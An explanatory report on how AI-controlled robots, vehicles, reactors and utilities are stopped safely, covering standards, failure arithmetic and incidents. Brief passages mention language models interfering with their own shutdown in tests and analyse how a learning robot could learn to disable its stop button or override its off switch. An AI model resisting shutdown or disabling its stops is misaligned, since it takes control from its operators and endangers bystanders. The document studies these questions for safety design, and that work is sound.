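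Muting breaks the rule that AI may add a stop but never remove one. Suppose the forklift's scanner misses one person in 100,000 and the camera model misses one in 1,000. If the model can only add stops, and the two miss people independently, one person in 100 million goes unnoticed. If the model can mute the scanner, everyone the model misses goes unnoticed. That is one person in 1,000, 100 times as many as with the scanner alone.

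Business Report, summarizing a Bloomberg article, says NVIDIA wants redundancy, so that one system can step in when another misreads a scene. The scanner can't do that while it is muted.

Discarding reports prevents needless stops but can make this worse. If the discarded report was of a worker entering the loading area, the scanner may stay muted. Designers could require the cameras to keep renewing the muting, much as a wireless stop button keeps sending a heartbeat signal. A late or missing renewal would switch the scanner back on.

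NVIDIA claims that the system is more reliable than onboard sensors alone, but its account gives no detection rates. The inspection company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the trailer example as a safety concept, but that inspection does not certify a working installation. In June 2026, NVIDIA offered the software only as early access, and Digit's system still needed certification by an outside body. NVIDIA's own accredited laboratory helps manufacturers prepare for that certification.

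The hardware is the easier part to certify. NVIDIA describes the safety island as capable of SIL 3, but that rating doesn't measure how often the camera model fails to detect someone crouching behind a pallet. TR 5469 explains that tests of such a model give no firm upper limit on its error rate. They can give a statistical estimate, but it holds only if test conditions sufficiently resemble actual use.

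The amount of testing can also be impractical. If a system runs for n hours without a dangerous failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. To show that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, as PL d requires, the system must run for 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, which would take 342 years with one installation or 3.4 years with 100. A new version of the model, or a warehouse with different lighting, would cast doubt on the results.

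The monitor is difficult to certify too. TR 5469 warns that simple limits on the input are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, and that image classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. If the monitor itself uses AI, the designer has to justify how independent it is of the model it checks. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex design from control to perception. It notes that duplicate learned components tend to share faults, so it combines different methods.

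NVIDIA's Amit Goel said in a Wall Street Journal article, republished by Mint, that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" must exchange information often. A humanoid robot may fall on someone if a stop cuts its power, so its safety controller needs more information than a relay does. The controller can still be separate from the AI if it uses the AI's information only to tighten limits. If that information is used to loosen limits, as in muting, the AI's perception has to meet the standard of a safety function.

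### A robot that learns from its interruptions

Separating a stop from the AI protects the stop whatever the AI is trying to do. Some researchers have instead asked how to build an AI that has no reason to interfere with a stop. Language models have interfered with their own shutdown in artificial tests. Perez judges that engineers have made real progress on preventing this but have no robust solution.

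In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a method called reinforcement learning. The robot can stay in a warehouse and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry in a box for a reward of 1. Without interruptions, it learns to go outside. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns only 0.5 per trip on average, and the robot learns to stay inside. Because shutdowns reduce its reward, a robot that could disable its stop button might also learn to do so.

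The result depends on how the robot learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, estimate the value of an action from the reward it brings and the value of the next action. Q-learning uses the best next action, even if someone prevented the robot from taking it. Outside, the best next action is to carry a box, so going out keeps its value of 1. Sarsa uses the action that actually followed, which in the rain is the shutdown, so its estimate for going out falls to 0.5.

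Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning eventually learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, and that Sarsa does not. A small change fixes Sarsa by having the robot update its estimate after an interruption with an action it would have chosen itself.

The proof assumes that the robot faces a finite number of situations, can get from any of them to any other, and keeps trying every action in each one. The button must sometimes fail during learning to give the robot enough chances to try them. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, the button works with probability 1 − c/√n on the robot's nth visit to a situation, where c is a constant and 0 < c ≤ 1. If c is 1, the button fails 10% of the time on the 100th visit and 1% of the time on the 10,000th. Such failure rates are unacceptable for an emergency stop, so the method suits only routine interruptions.

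Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the robot's behaviour directly, can have this property. Developers often train language models with methods from this family.

### A robot that lets a person decide

Orseau and Armstrong's robot learns to disregard interruptions, whereas *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that treats them as information. This robot aims to benefit a person but is unsure what benefits her. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch the robot off.

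Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The person knows which, but the robot does not. Its options have these expected values:

- Acting without asking: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to a person who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 = 6
- Deferring to a person who errs with probability e: 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e

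Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a perfect judge than by taking its other options, and that it does strictly better if it believes its action could be either good or bad. If the person makes mistakes, deferring is still best as long as they err less than 43% of the time. Above that rate, the robot does better to switch itself off.

The table shows that a robot has less reason to defer when it gives a higher probability to the good outcome.

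| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | The robot stops deferring if the person errs more than | It then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% of the time | Switches itself off |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% of the time | Acts without asking |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% of the time | Acts without asking |

An AI system is sometimes right to ignore a person's attempt to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. But a robot with misplaced confidence in its own judgment would also ignore a trained technician.

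The fixed error rate e is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might have, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. It would defer more, but it would also be worse at choosing useful actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions available.

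The result also assumes that the designers succeeded in giving the robot the goal of benefiting the person. A robot with another goal, such as maximizing the number of bins it delivers, has no such reason to defer. The model covers a single decision, in which the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. A warehouse robot with cameras and access to the order records would have other sources. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

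## Machines that are not safe when the power is cut

After an emergency stop, the bin-fetching robot stands still with its brake on and no torque in its wheels. A two-legged robot would fall over without power, because its motors keep it upright. Cars, chemical reactors and water networks can also become unsafe when the power is cut. In each case something has to keep working during the stop, so the designer must choose the safe state first and then work out how to reach it.

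### Why a humanoid falls

A two-legged robot stays upright by correcting its joints many times a second. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains that if a category 0 stop cuts the power in mid-stride, the robot can no longer catch or lower itself, and its fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. Some humanoids weigh almost 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished. Manufacturers told the newspaper that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid, but these robots are only starting to enter workplaces.

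A rough calculation shows how little time a bystander has. Treat the robot as a stiff, uniform pole of length L = 1.7 metres that tips over around its feet. Its top reaches the floor at:

√(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) = 7.1 metres per second

That is about 25 kilometres per hour. If the robot is leaning by 5 degrees when it loses torque, the fall takes about 1.2 seconds. A bystander who needs one second to react has 0.2 seconds left to get out of the way. A real robot's knees and hips would buckle, so it would fall differently, but it could still hit someone before they moved.

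### Four ways to stop a humanoid

*Built for the Real World* describes how Agility Robotics developed the stops on its humanoid robot Digit. The company's third-generation robot at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell if it lost contact with the controller. Stopping when contact is lost protects people from a wheeled robot, but it created a new danger with Digit because the robot could fall. Agility later put a safety controller inside Digit and added a category 1 stop, which brings the robot to a controlled halt before cutting the power.

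The robot can finish such a stop by crouching until it can rest on the floor without power. Crouching requires the battery, the leg motors, the sensors that measure tilt and joint angles, and the software that balances the robot. The stop therefore relies on many of the parts whose failure might have made it necessary.

The timer in a category 1 stop also works less well on a humanoid. On a wheeled robot, it removes the torque if the drive fails to brake, but removing the torque from a humanoid that has failed to crouch makes it fall. If crouching takes 2 seconds and the timer allows 2.5, the arms may also stay powered for 2.5 seconds beside the person who pressed the button. The designer could cut power to the arms first, but the dropping arms would shift the robot's weight while it is trying to balance.

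A Chinese standard for humanoid robots requires a predictable response when a robot loses its control link. Robotics & Automation News (2026) gives freezing in place and slowly lowering the arms as examples. A balancing robot still needs power and working balance control while frozen, and it may fall anyway if it freezes with a foot in the air.

Neura Robotics has a different plan for its 80-kilogram robot 4NE1. Founder David Reger told the Wall Street Journal that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance, and if it can't, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building. The robot needs enough working joints to control the collapse. This should keep it from toppling across an aisle, but would not protect someone kneeling at its feet. Because this is a manufacturer's claim, buyers should ask to see tests with different joints disabled.

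Keeping people away from a robot protects them even if every part of it fails. Agility says that every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers when its motion or stability could endanger employees. Without a fence, the robot needs a large clear zone. For example, a robot that falls with an arm stretched out might reach 2.2 metres from its feet. If its sensors and safety controller need 0.1 seconds to respond and the fall takes 1.2 seconds, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second would cover another 2.1 metres in those 1.3 seconds. The robot would therefore have to detect people at least 4.3 metres away, which is more than the width of many warehouse aisles.

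Some manufacturers avoid legs. Dexmate puts the battery and electronics of its robots in a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low. Co-founder Yuzhe Qin said, "It will not fall." That is reasonable for a robot standing still, but hard braking can tip a wheeled robot forward if its deceleration exceeds gb/h, where b is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels and h is the height of the centre of mass.

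A 100-kilogram robot with b = 0.35 metres and h = 0.5 metres can brake at up to 6.9 m/s² without tipping. If it lifts a 20-kilogram box to 2.3 metres, directly above its own centre of mass, the combined centre of mass rises to 0.8 metres and the limit falls to 4.3 m/s². An emergency stop at 5 m/s² would then tip it over. The robot must either brake more gently with a raised load or travel with the load lowered.

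| Answer | What has to keep working during the stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled crouch | Battery, leg motors, tilt sensors and balance software | A fault in any of them can turn the stop into a fall |
| Folding in place | Enough joints to steer the collapse | Anyone at the robot's feet is still in danger |
| Clear zone | A fence, or sensors that detect people far enough away | The robot cannot work close to people |
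| Wheeled base | Brakes on the wheels and arms | The robot cannot climb stairs and may tip when it brakes with a high load |

False stops matter more on a humanoid than on a wheeled robot, because the humanoid may fall each time it stops. Suppose 100 humanoids each stop ten times a day, and they successfully crouch to a stop 999 times out of 1,000. On average, one would fall every day. Making the sensors more cautious would cause more stops and therefore more falls.

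Fogliazza, Calegari and colleagues report in *Practical guidance* that the most dangerous situations they observed in RECOLL, a factory-robot project, came during and after the robot's emergency states. Conservative safety rules had triggered these states, mostly after harmless interactions. A single project can't show how common this is, but it gives designers a reason to assess both the stop and the restart as hazards.

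### ISO 25785-1 and the arguments about it

No published ISO standard covers an industrial robot that has to balance. According to *ISO/NP 25785-1*, the British Standards Institution's notice of a proposed standard, ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 for service robots doesn't address industrial workplaces. A study group at the engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable without active control. MIT Technology Review reported that the group identified physical stability as the main safety problem for humanoids.

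The proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. Carole Franklin of A3, the American automation trade association, says the industry struggles to agree on what a humanoid is, so the committee grouped robots by whether they can fall when they lose power. The standard would presumably not cover Dexmate's robots, because their wheeled bases stay upright without power.

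The standard applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it won't cover a humanoid that serves customers in a shop or cleans a home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls, and the hazards of handling dangerous loads such as molten metal. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 will cover integrating it into a workplace.

In June 2026, ISO listed Part 1 as a committee draft that the committee's members were still commenting on. Franklin expects publication around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. Work on a European version began in January 2026, according to the entry *prEN ISO 25785-1* in the project list of DIN, the German standards institute.

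Drew reports in *Robot Makers Wrestle With How to Safely Pull the Plug on Humanoids* that work on the standard has revealed disagreement among roboticists about how strict it should be. Novanta, a supplier that belongs to the working group, wants the standard to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. It argues in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that overly prescriptive rules could hold back new control methods.

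A prescriptive rule might require every humanoid to have a category 1 stop with a stated reliability, while an outcome rule might require that a robot that loses power never hits anyone more than a metre away. The outcome rule would allow both Neura's folding robot and Agility's controlled stop, but it would need a fair test. That test would have to cover falls in mid-stride, on a slope and with a load, since a robot that folds neatly when standing may topple when walking. Prather argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards overlook dynamic stability, so they offer little basis for such a test.

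The people drafting the rules often work for companies that will have to follow them. Tech Briefs (2025) lists Boston Dynamics, Agility and A3 as the leaders of the American delegation. Their engineers know how these robots fail, but Agility also stands to gain if the standard favours the kind of safety system it has already built. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, said publicly in 2025 that humanoids lacked even the basic red button that stops a robot, and that none was yet safe enough to share a space with people without barriers.

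### The lawsuit against Figure

A lawsuit against the humanoid robot maker Figure AI concerns this kind of safety work. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

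Kowatek's *Figure AI details plan to improve humanoid robot safety in the workplace* reports that Gruendel had earlier announced a plan to have an independent laboratory certify the robot's battery, electrical system and safety controls. According to Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, the complaint alleges that Figure dropped certification of the emergency stop, and that employees stood near robots without reliable emergency-stop controls. The law firm DDG writes that Gruendel says he advised the company in writing to keep a certified emergency stop.

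Figure denied the allegations and told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. The complaint is one party's account. Even if it were all true, it would show only how one company treated its emergency stop, not which kind of stop works best on a humanoid.

### Driverless vehicles that stop in the road

A car doesn't fall over when it stops, but the traffic around it keeps moving. Suppose a driverless car halts in a motorway lane just past a bend. A driver behind, travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), first sees it from 80 metres away. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and brakes that slow the car at 6 m/s², the driver needs this distance to stop:

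30 × 1.5 + 30² / (2 × 6) = 45 + 75 = 120 metres

The driver hits the stationary car at about 79 kilometres per hour. Pulling onto the hard shoulder would have avoided the crash, but the driverless car needs its steering, brakes, sensors and computer to get there. If the nearest safe place is 400 metres away and the car slows to 10 metres per second, they all have to keep working for 40 seconds. Relying on them for that long is reasonable after a lost data connection. If the car has lost its forward sensors, stopping in the lane with its hazard lights on may do less harm than driving on.

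Pulling over can also be the wrong choice. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over with her underneath. Cruise recalled the software the following month. A vehicle that has hit something should stay where it is until a person has checked around and beneath it.

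Many vehicles stopping at once can block the streets even if each one stops carefully. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco left about 130,000 customers without electricity and switched off many traffic lights. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at the dark junctions and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker before crossing, and the power failure caused a sudden rise in these requests, so some cars had to wait for an answer.

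Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a car's request, so they clear 20 requests a minute. If 40 requests arrive every minute for ten minutes, 200 cars are still waiting at the end, and the last one waits ten minutes. The cars all depend on the same remote team, like two stop apps that depend on the same cloud account. An operator can reduce this dependence by letting cars handle common situations alone, or by having a car that gets no answer pull over where it blocks nobody.

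Perez distinguishes the simple stop on an escalator from networked stops, which he models on the railway. In a network, stopping one part can affect many others. A fleet-wide stop command for road vehicles should therefore send each car to a suitable parking place instead of stopping them all where they are. The slow heartbeat that parks warehouse robots after a minute without contact would need the same change before anyone used it on a road.

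### Shutting down a chemical reactor

A chemical reactor can go on heating up after its controls have switched off. Consider a vessel in which one chemical flows slowly into another, and the two release heat as they react. Perez calls the shutdown of a process plant sequenced, because the steps have to happen in the right order:

1. Close the feed valve so that no more of the reactive chemical enters.
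2. Keep the cooling water and the stirrer running until the chemical already inside has reacted.
3. If the pressure rises too far, release gas to a flare, which burns it, or a scrubber, which washes out the harmful part.
4. Once the contents are cool and the pressure is low, switch off the pumps and the stirrer.

Suppose the reactor runs at 80 °C and a dangerous second reaction starts at 140 °C. It contains 2,000 kilograms of liquid, which needs 2 kilojoules per kilogram to warm by one degree. About 100 kilograms of the added chemical has not yet reacted, and each kilogram will release 2,000 kilojoules. Without cooling, the temperature rises by:

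(100 × 2,000) / (2,000 × 2) = 50 °C

If an emergency button closes the feed and cuts power to the cooling at the same moment, the reactor reaches 130 °C, which is close to the limit. If the cooling stops first and the feed continues for two more minutes at 0.2 kilograms per second, another 24 kilograms enters. The temperature then reaches 142 °C and the second reaction begins. If the feed stops and the cooling keeps removing 400 kilowatts, it carries away the heat in a little over eight minutes, and the temperature need not rise.

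The stirrer matters as much as the cooling. If it stops, the two chemicals may settle into separate layers. An operator who restarts it later could mix them suddenly and release the heat all at once.

Designers also have to plan for a complete loss of power. They choose a fail position for each valve, which is the position it takes when its power or compressed air fails. Springs can close the feed valve and open the cooling valve. A relief valve needs no power because the pressure in the vessel opens it. Loss of the cooling pump is harder to handle because it requires a backup generator or a tank high enough to supply water by gravity.

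### A separate safety system, and four sizes of stop

A safety instrumented system (SIS) is the process plant's counterpart to the safety controller on a robot. It has its own sensors, computer, and valves or circuit breakers, and it acts when the ordinary controls fail to keep the process within limits. Suppose an AI agent requests a higher feed rate to increase output, and the plant's control computer carries out the request. If the reactor reaches 100 °C, the SIS closes the feed valve regardless of the agent's request.

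If the control system and the safety instrumented system (SIS) shared a thermometer and it stuck at 80 °C, neither would respond to a further rise in temperature. The agent must also be unable to change the SIS, as with a robot's safety controller. Attackers have targeted safety instrumented systems before.

An AI agent can make a plant less safe without touching its SIS, much like the warehouse planner that chooses busy aisles. Suppose the SIS fails on one demand in 1,000, and the reactor reaches the limit once every ten years. The SIS then fails when needed about once in 10,000 years. If the agent runs the reactor hotter to gain output, and the SIS has to act once a year, it fails when needed about once in 1,000 years. Operators should therefore count how often the SIS acts and treat an increase as a warning, even if the SIS has worked every time.

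Plants arrange their shutdowns in levels so that a small fault does not stop everything. The names and number of levels vary, but a typical arrangement looks like this:

| Level | What stops | Example of a trigger | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | One pump or compressor | An overheated bearing | The rest of the unit, often on a spare pump |
| Unit | One reactor, in the sequence above | High temperature | Its cooling and the neighbouring units |
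| Area | All units that share a feed or a hazard | A gas leak | Cooling, the control room and other areas |
| Site | All production and incoming pipelines | A major fire | Cooling, fire pumps, alarms, emergency lighting and communications |

A higher-level stop normally triggers the stops below it. A site stop needs its own sequence because units that are safe to stop one at a time may overload shared equipment if they stop together. Suppose five units each release 40 tonnes of gas an hour when they depressurize, and their shared flare can burn 120 tonnes an hour. If all five vent at once, they release 200 tonnes an hour. The site could instead vent the three most dangerous units first and the other two as the flow falls.

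A single "stop everything" button can still start such a shutdown, because the SIS controls the order of the steps. An AI agent that tried to improvise the same shutdown by sending individual commands could get the order wrong or lose its connection halfway through.

### AI in power and water networks

When a utility's AI fails, the safe state is usually continued service without the AI, because customers depend on the service. A water company that responded by shutting down every pump would cause a water shortage.

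In their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology (OT), CISA, Australia's ASD and their partners ask operators to design AI systems that can fail without disrupting critical operations. They place responsibility for physical safety on people and conclude that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They mainly associate smaller predictive models with the plant's controls and LLMs with business networks, where LLMs can work on data exported from the plant.

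Human supervision of the AI should depend on whether it advises or acts. If it only recommends maintenance, engineers can review its recommendations through their existing change procedure. AI that directly influences the controls needs more caution, because a problem may escalate before anyone notices it. The agencies recommend limiting such control when no person is involved. Where AI does update the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds and readings from other sensors to determine when a person should step in.

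People supervise an AI poorly if it raises too many false alarms. The agencies advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks a pump every hour and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of checks. If the pump has one real fault a year, the operator gets about 88 false alarms for each real fault and may well start to ignore the alarms.

The guidance also calls for a failsafe that returns any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set the performance thresholds below which this switch happens, and include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI in their emergency procedures. They should also ask suppliers whether a device works without a constant internet connection and whether the operator can switch off its AI features. Otherwise the plant may have no conventional control to return to. The agencies'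 advice is voluntary.

An AI model might schedule the pump at a pumping station to fill a water tank using cheap electricity. A conventional controller can take over, starting the pump when the tank is 20% full and stopping it at 90%. If the AI fails, leaving the pump on its last command is dangerous. Suppose the tank holds 2,000 cubic metres and is 60% full, customers use 250 cubic metres an hour, and the pump delivers 650. The tank will overflow after two hours if the last command was "on", or run dry after 4.8 hours if it was "off". The failsafe should block the AI's commands and hand the pump to the conventional controller.

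If faulty sensor data caused the AI to fail, the conventional controller may be using the same data. Before relying on that controller, an operator should check its water level reading against another gauge.

### Whether staff can still run the plant by hand

Manual control is the last fallback, and it depends on having enough people. Suppose the utility has 30 such stations and the conventional controllers fail too. Filling each tank from 20% to 90% takes 3.5 hours, and customers drain it back to 20% in another 5.6. A technician must visit each station twice every 9.1 hours, once to start the pump and once to stop it, which comes to about 6.6 visits an hour across the network. If driving and switching take half an hour per visit, four technicians can make eight visits an hour, but three can make only six. If the utility cuts its crew from four to three because the AI works well, even excellent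 technicians can no longer run all 30 stations by hand.

CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend writing clear procedures and training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage and what they can see or hear.

The agencies also argue that human oversight keeps people trained for an emergency. That seems true only if the oversight involves tasks like those in an emergency. Someone who approves an AI's pump schedule every morning practices reading schedules, but during a failure that person has to decide which tank to fill first, find the right switch and notice when a gauge is wrong.

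Practising on the real plant is more likely to keep those skills. A utility could run one station on conventional control for a shift each month and have a technician operate it by hand for part of that shift. Like a proof test of a redundant channel, this can reveal a stuck switch or an outdated procedure, as well as a technician who has forgotten what to do. The guidance sets no interval, so each operator has to choose one. A plant with high staff turnover will need shorter intervals, because new employees may never have worked without the AI.

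### When a robot loses its permission halfway through a task

An operator may withdraw an AI-controlled robot's authorization when nothing is broken and nobody is in danger, for example because the job was cancelled or someone suspects that the agent has been following an intruder's instructions. Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes this case from a fault or a hazard, because an action can be safe but no longer authorized. His 2026 proposal requires approved exits that suit each stage of the task.

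Stopping immediately is often the wrong exit, since stopping a physical action midway can create a risk of its own. Suppose a robot arm takes a tray of hot glass from an oven and puts it on a cooling rack:

| When permission is withdrawn | Approved exit |
|---|---|
| Before the arm reaches the oven | Stop and stay there |
| While the arm is inside the oven without a tray | Withdraw the arm, close the door and stop |
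| While the arm is carrying a tray | Put the tray on the nearest empty rack and stop |
| While the arm is letting go of the tray | Finish letting go, move clear and stop |

Some plants already have part of this plan. Gill-Lakhowal points to valves' fail positions, existing safety functions, and two standards, PackML for packaging machines and ISA-88 for batch processes. Both standards define what a machine does when an operator holds, stops or aborts a job. Engineers still need to check that these ways of stopping cover every stage of the AI's possible actions, particularly if it can combine steps in an unplanned order.

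The robot's local controller should have permission to carry out the exit, but only using the approved movements. If the agent had to direct the exit, the operator would be relying on the system whose authority had just ended. An emergency stop must still override the exit, so that if someone steps in front of the arm, it stops with the tray in its gripper.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing permission at random points and comparing the robot's response with the approved plan. Random tests can miss short stages. If the task takes 20 seconds and letting go of the tray takes one, a random test has a 5% chance of occurring during that second. The team would need 59 tests for a 95% chance of testing the release at least once, so it should also test each stage deliberately. Gill-Lakhowal also recommends recording how quickly the withdrawal reached the motors, who had approved the exit, and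 what authority the robot had throughout.

After any of these stops, someone has to decide when the machine may restart. Universal Robots' *Ignoring Robot Stops* requires a deliberate user action after a protective stop, such as one caused by a collision, and forbids automatic resets. The same caution makes sense for the machines below, even if an AI agent reports that everything looks ready.

| Machine | Safe state | What must stay powered | Who may restart it |
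|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot on a level floor | Standing still with the brake on | Nothing in the drive | A person who has checked the area around it |
| Balancing humanoid | Resting on the floor, or folded in place | Leg motors, tilt sensors and balance control until it is down | A trained person beside it, after checking for damage |
| Robot arm holding a heavy load | Load lowered or held by brakes | The gripper, if it needs power to hold | A person who can see the whole cell |
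| Driverless car | Parked out of traffic; stationary at once after a collision | Steering, brakes and sensors until it stops, then hazard lights | A remote operator with a clear view, or someone at the car after a collision |
| Chemical reactor | Feed closed, contents cool and pressure low | Cooling, stirrer, sensors and SIS | The shift supervisor, after finding the cause |
| Water pumping station | Running on conventional or manual control | Pump, level gauge and conventional controller | A control-room operator decides when the AI may resume |

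## When the stop or the remote link is misused

If a supervisor can halt 100 warehouse robots remotely, an intruder who steals the supervisor's password can halt them too. Every extra remote stop adds a device or an account that someone could misuse. Suppose each remote stop has an independent 1% chance per year of being used for a malicious shutdown. With five remote stops, the chance of at least one malicious shutdown is about 4.9% a year. But extra stops also reduce the chance that a real emergency goes unanswered, so a designer has to weigh the two risks against each other.

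A remote link is more dangerous if it carries more than stop commands. If the robots' maker also uses it to install software, an intruder could raise the robots' speed limit or shrink the zone in which a scanner detects people. The robots would keep working, and people might not notice the change until a robot hit someone.

### False stops on the railways

Polish trains have an emergency function called radio-stop that applies their brakes when they receive a radio signal. In August 2023, someone broadcast the signal without authorization and stopped about 20 trains, according to Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions*. The broadcasts also included the Russian national anthem. A few days later, unauthorized signals stopped another 25 trains in four regions, Reuters (2023) reported. By then, police had arrested two men over such signals,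 one of them a police officer. Andrzej Bartosiewicz, who heads an association of Polish security managers, told Industrial Cyber that the railway records several hundred cases of misuse a year, most of which people had long treated as hooliganism.

A similar false alarm halted four high-speed trains in Taiwan for nearly 50 minutes during a public holiday in 2026. DCOD's *Trains à Taïwan* (2026) reports that a student imitated the railway's highest-priority radio alarm. The network's security settings had not changed in 19 years. Investigators traced him through connection logs and camera footage. He said he had set off the alarm by accident, and he faces up to ten years in prison.

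An attacker may be able to stop trains without imitating a command. Trains also brake when they lose contact with GSM-R, the digital radio network that many European railways use, according to Piotr Combik, a colleague of Bartosiewicz. He warns that blocking this network could affect far more trains than a false radio-stop, which reaches only a few kilometres. In June 2026, a GSM-R fault halted trains across Germany, as ABC News reported in *Trains halted across Germany because of communication system problem* (2026). Engineers fixed it in about 90 minutes and found no evidence of an attack, according to SC Media's *Nationwide GSM-R outage halts German trains* (2026).

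Someone can stop a robot by jamming the signal from its wireless stop button, and better passwords won't prevent this. The designer can only limit how many machines depend on one radio link and make sure that each machine stops safely.

### Malware in a plant's safety system

An intruder who disables an emergency stop can cause a disaster, which is worse than the disruption caused by a false stop. In 2017, intruders reached the safety instrumented system (SIS) of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East through its office and control networks. They installed malware called Triton, which could give them complete remote control of the SIS, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). With that control, they could have kept the SIS from shutting the plant down in an emergency.

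Bugs in the malware prevented this, but the plant's owner could not have counted on them. Several safety controllers detected an anomaly and shut the plant down safely, and the investigation that followed uncovered the malware.

In December 2017, Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, said the evidence did not point to a vulnerability in its system, The Washington Times (2017) reported. It later disclosed a flaw in the controllers' software that had helped the intruders, according to Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric*. The company released a corrected version in June 2018, but the FBI warned in 2022 that some plants still used older versions. The customer's setup had also contributed, because someone had left the system in "program" mode, which allows changes to the safety program, according to Control Global's *Anatomy of a cyber-attack and successful recovery*.

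### What a manufacturer can reach

A manufacturer may have a legitimate connection that would let it, or anyone who broke into its systems, stop a customer's machine. Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo area, looked for such connections in 2025. It examined two electric buses, a new one from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL, inside a mountain, isolated from outside networks.

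Yutong could reach its bus's battery and power controls over a mobile connection for updates and diagnostics, according to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. In theory, it could stop the bus or make it unusable. Newsday reported that Yutong could not drive the bus remotely, and Ruter did not claim that the company had tried to interfere with any bus. The VDL bus had no such connection, but it also couldn't receive software fixes wirelessly.

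Yutong called remote control "technically impossible", Sustainable Bus reported in *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. Yutong said that the bus's communications unit had no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes, and that updates required the operator's approval. This leaves Ruter's main finding largely unanswered, because a bus can't drive without battery power, even if nobody touches its propulsion controls. RSIS (2026) reports that a British inquiry agreed with Ruter that someone could disable the buses remotely but found no evidence of sabotage. In Britain, workshops install updates on Yutong buses in person, according to a letter to a parliamentary committee summarized by Beyond the Vote (2026).

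The risk extends beyond one manufacturer or country. Jeppe Gaard of the Danish transport company Movia said that any electric bus or car with online software could in principle be deactivated (Thubron, *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down*). Movia now plans to tighten its security (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026, *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine*).

Ruter is adding firewalls and delaying incoming updates so that it can inspect them first. This is fairly easy on the Yutong bus because only one connection leads to its critical functions. Some Finnish owners have disconnected their buses altogether. A Helsinki transport official says in MTV Uutiset's *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja* that they lose remote diagnostics and may have trouble with warranty repairs.

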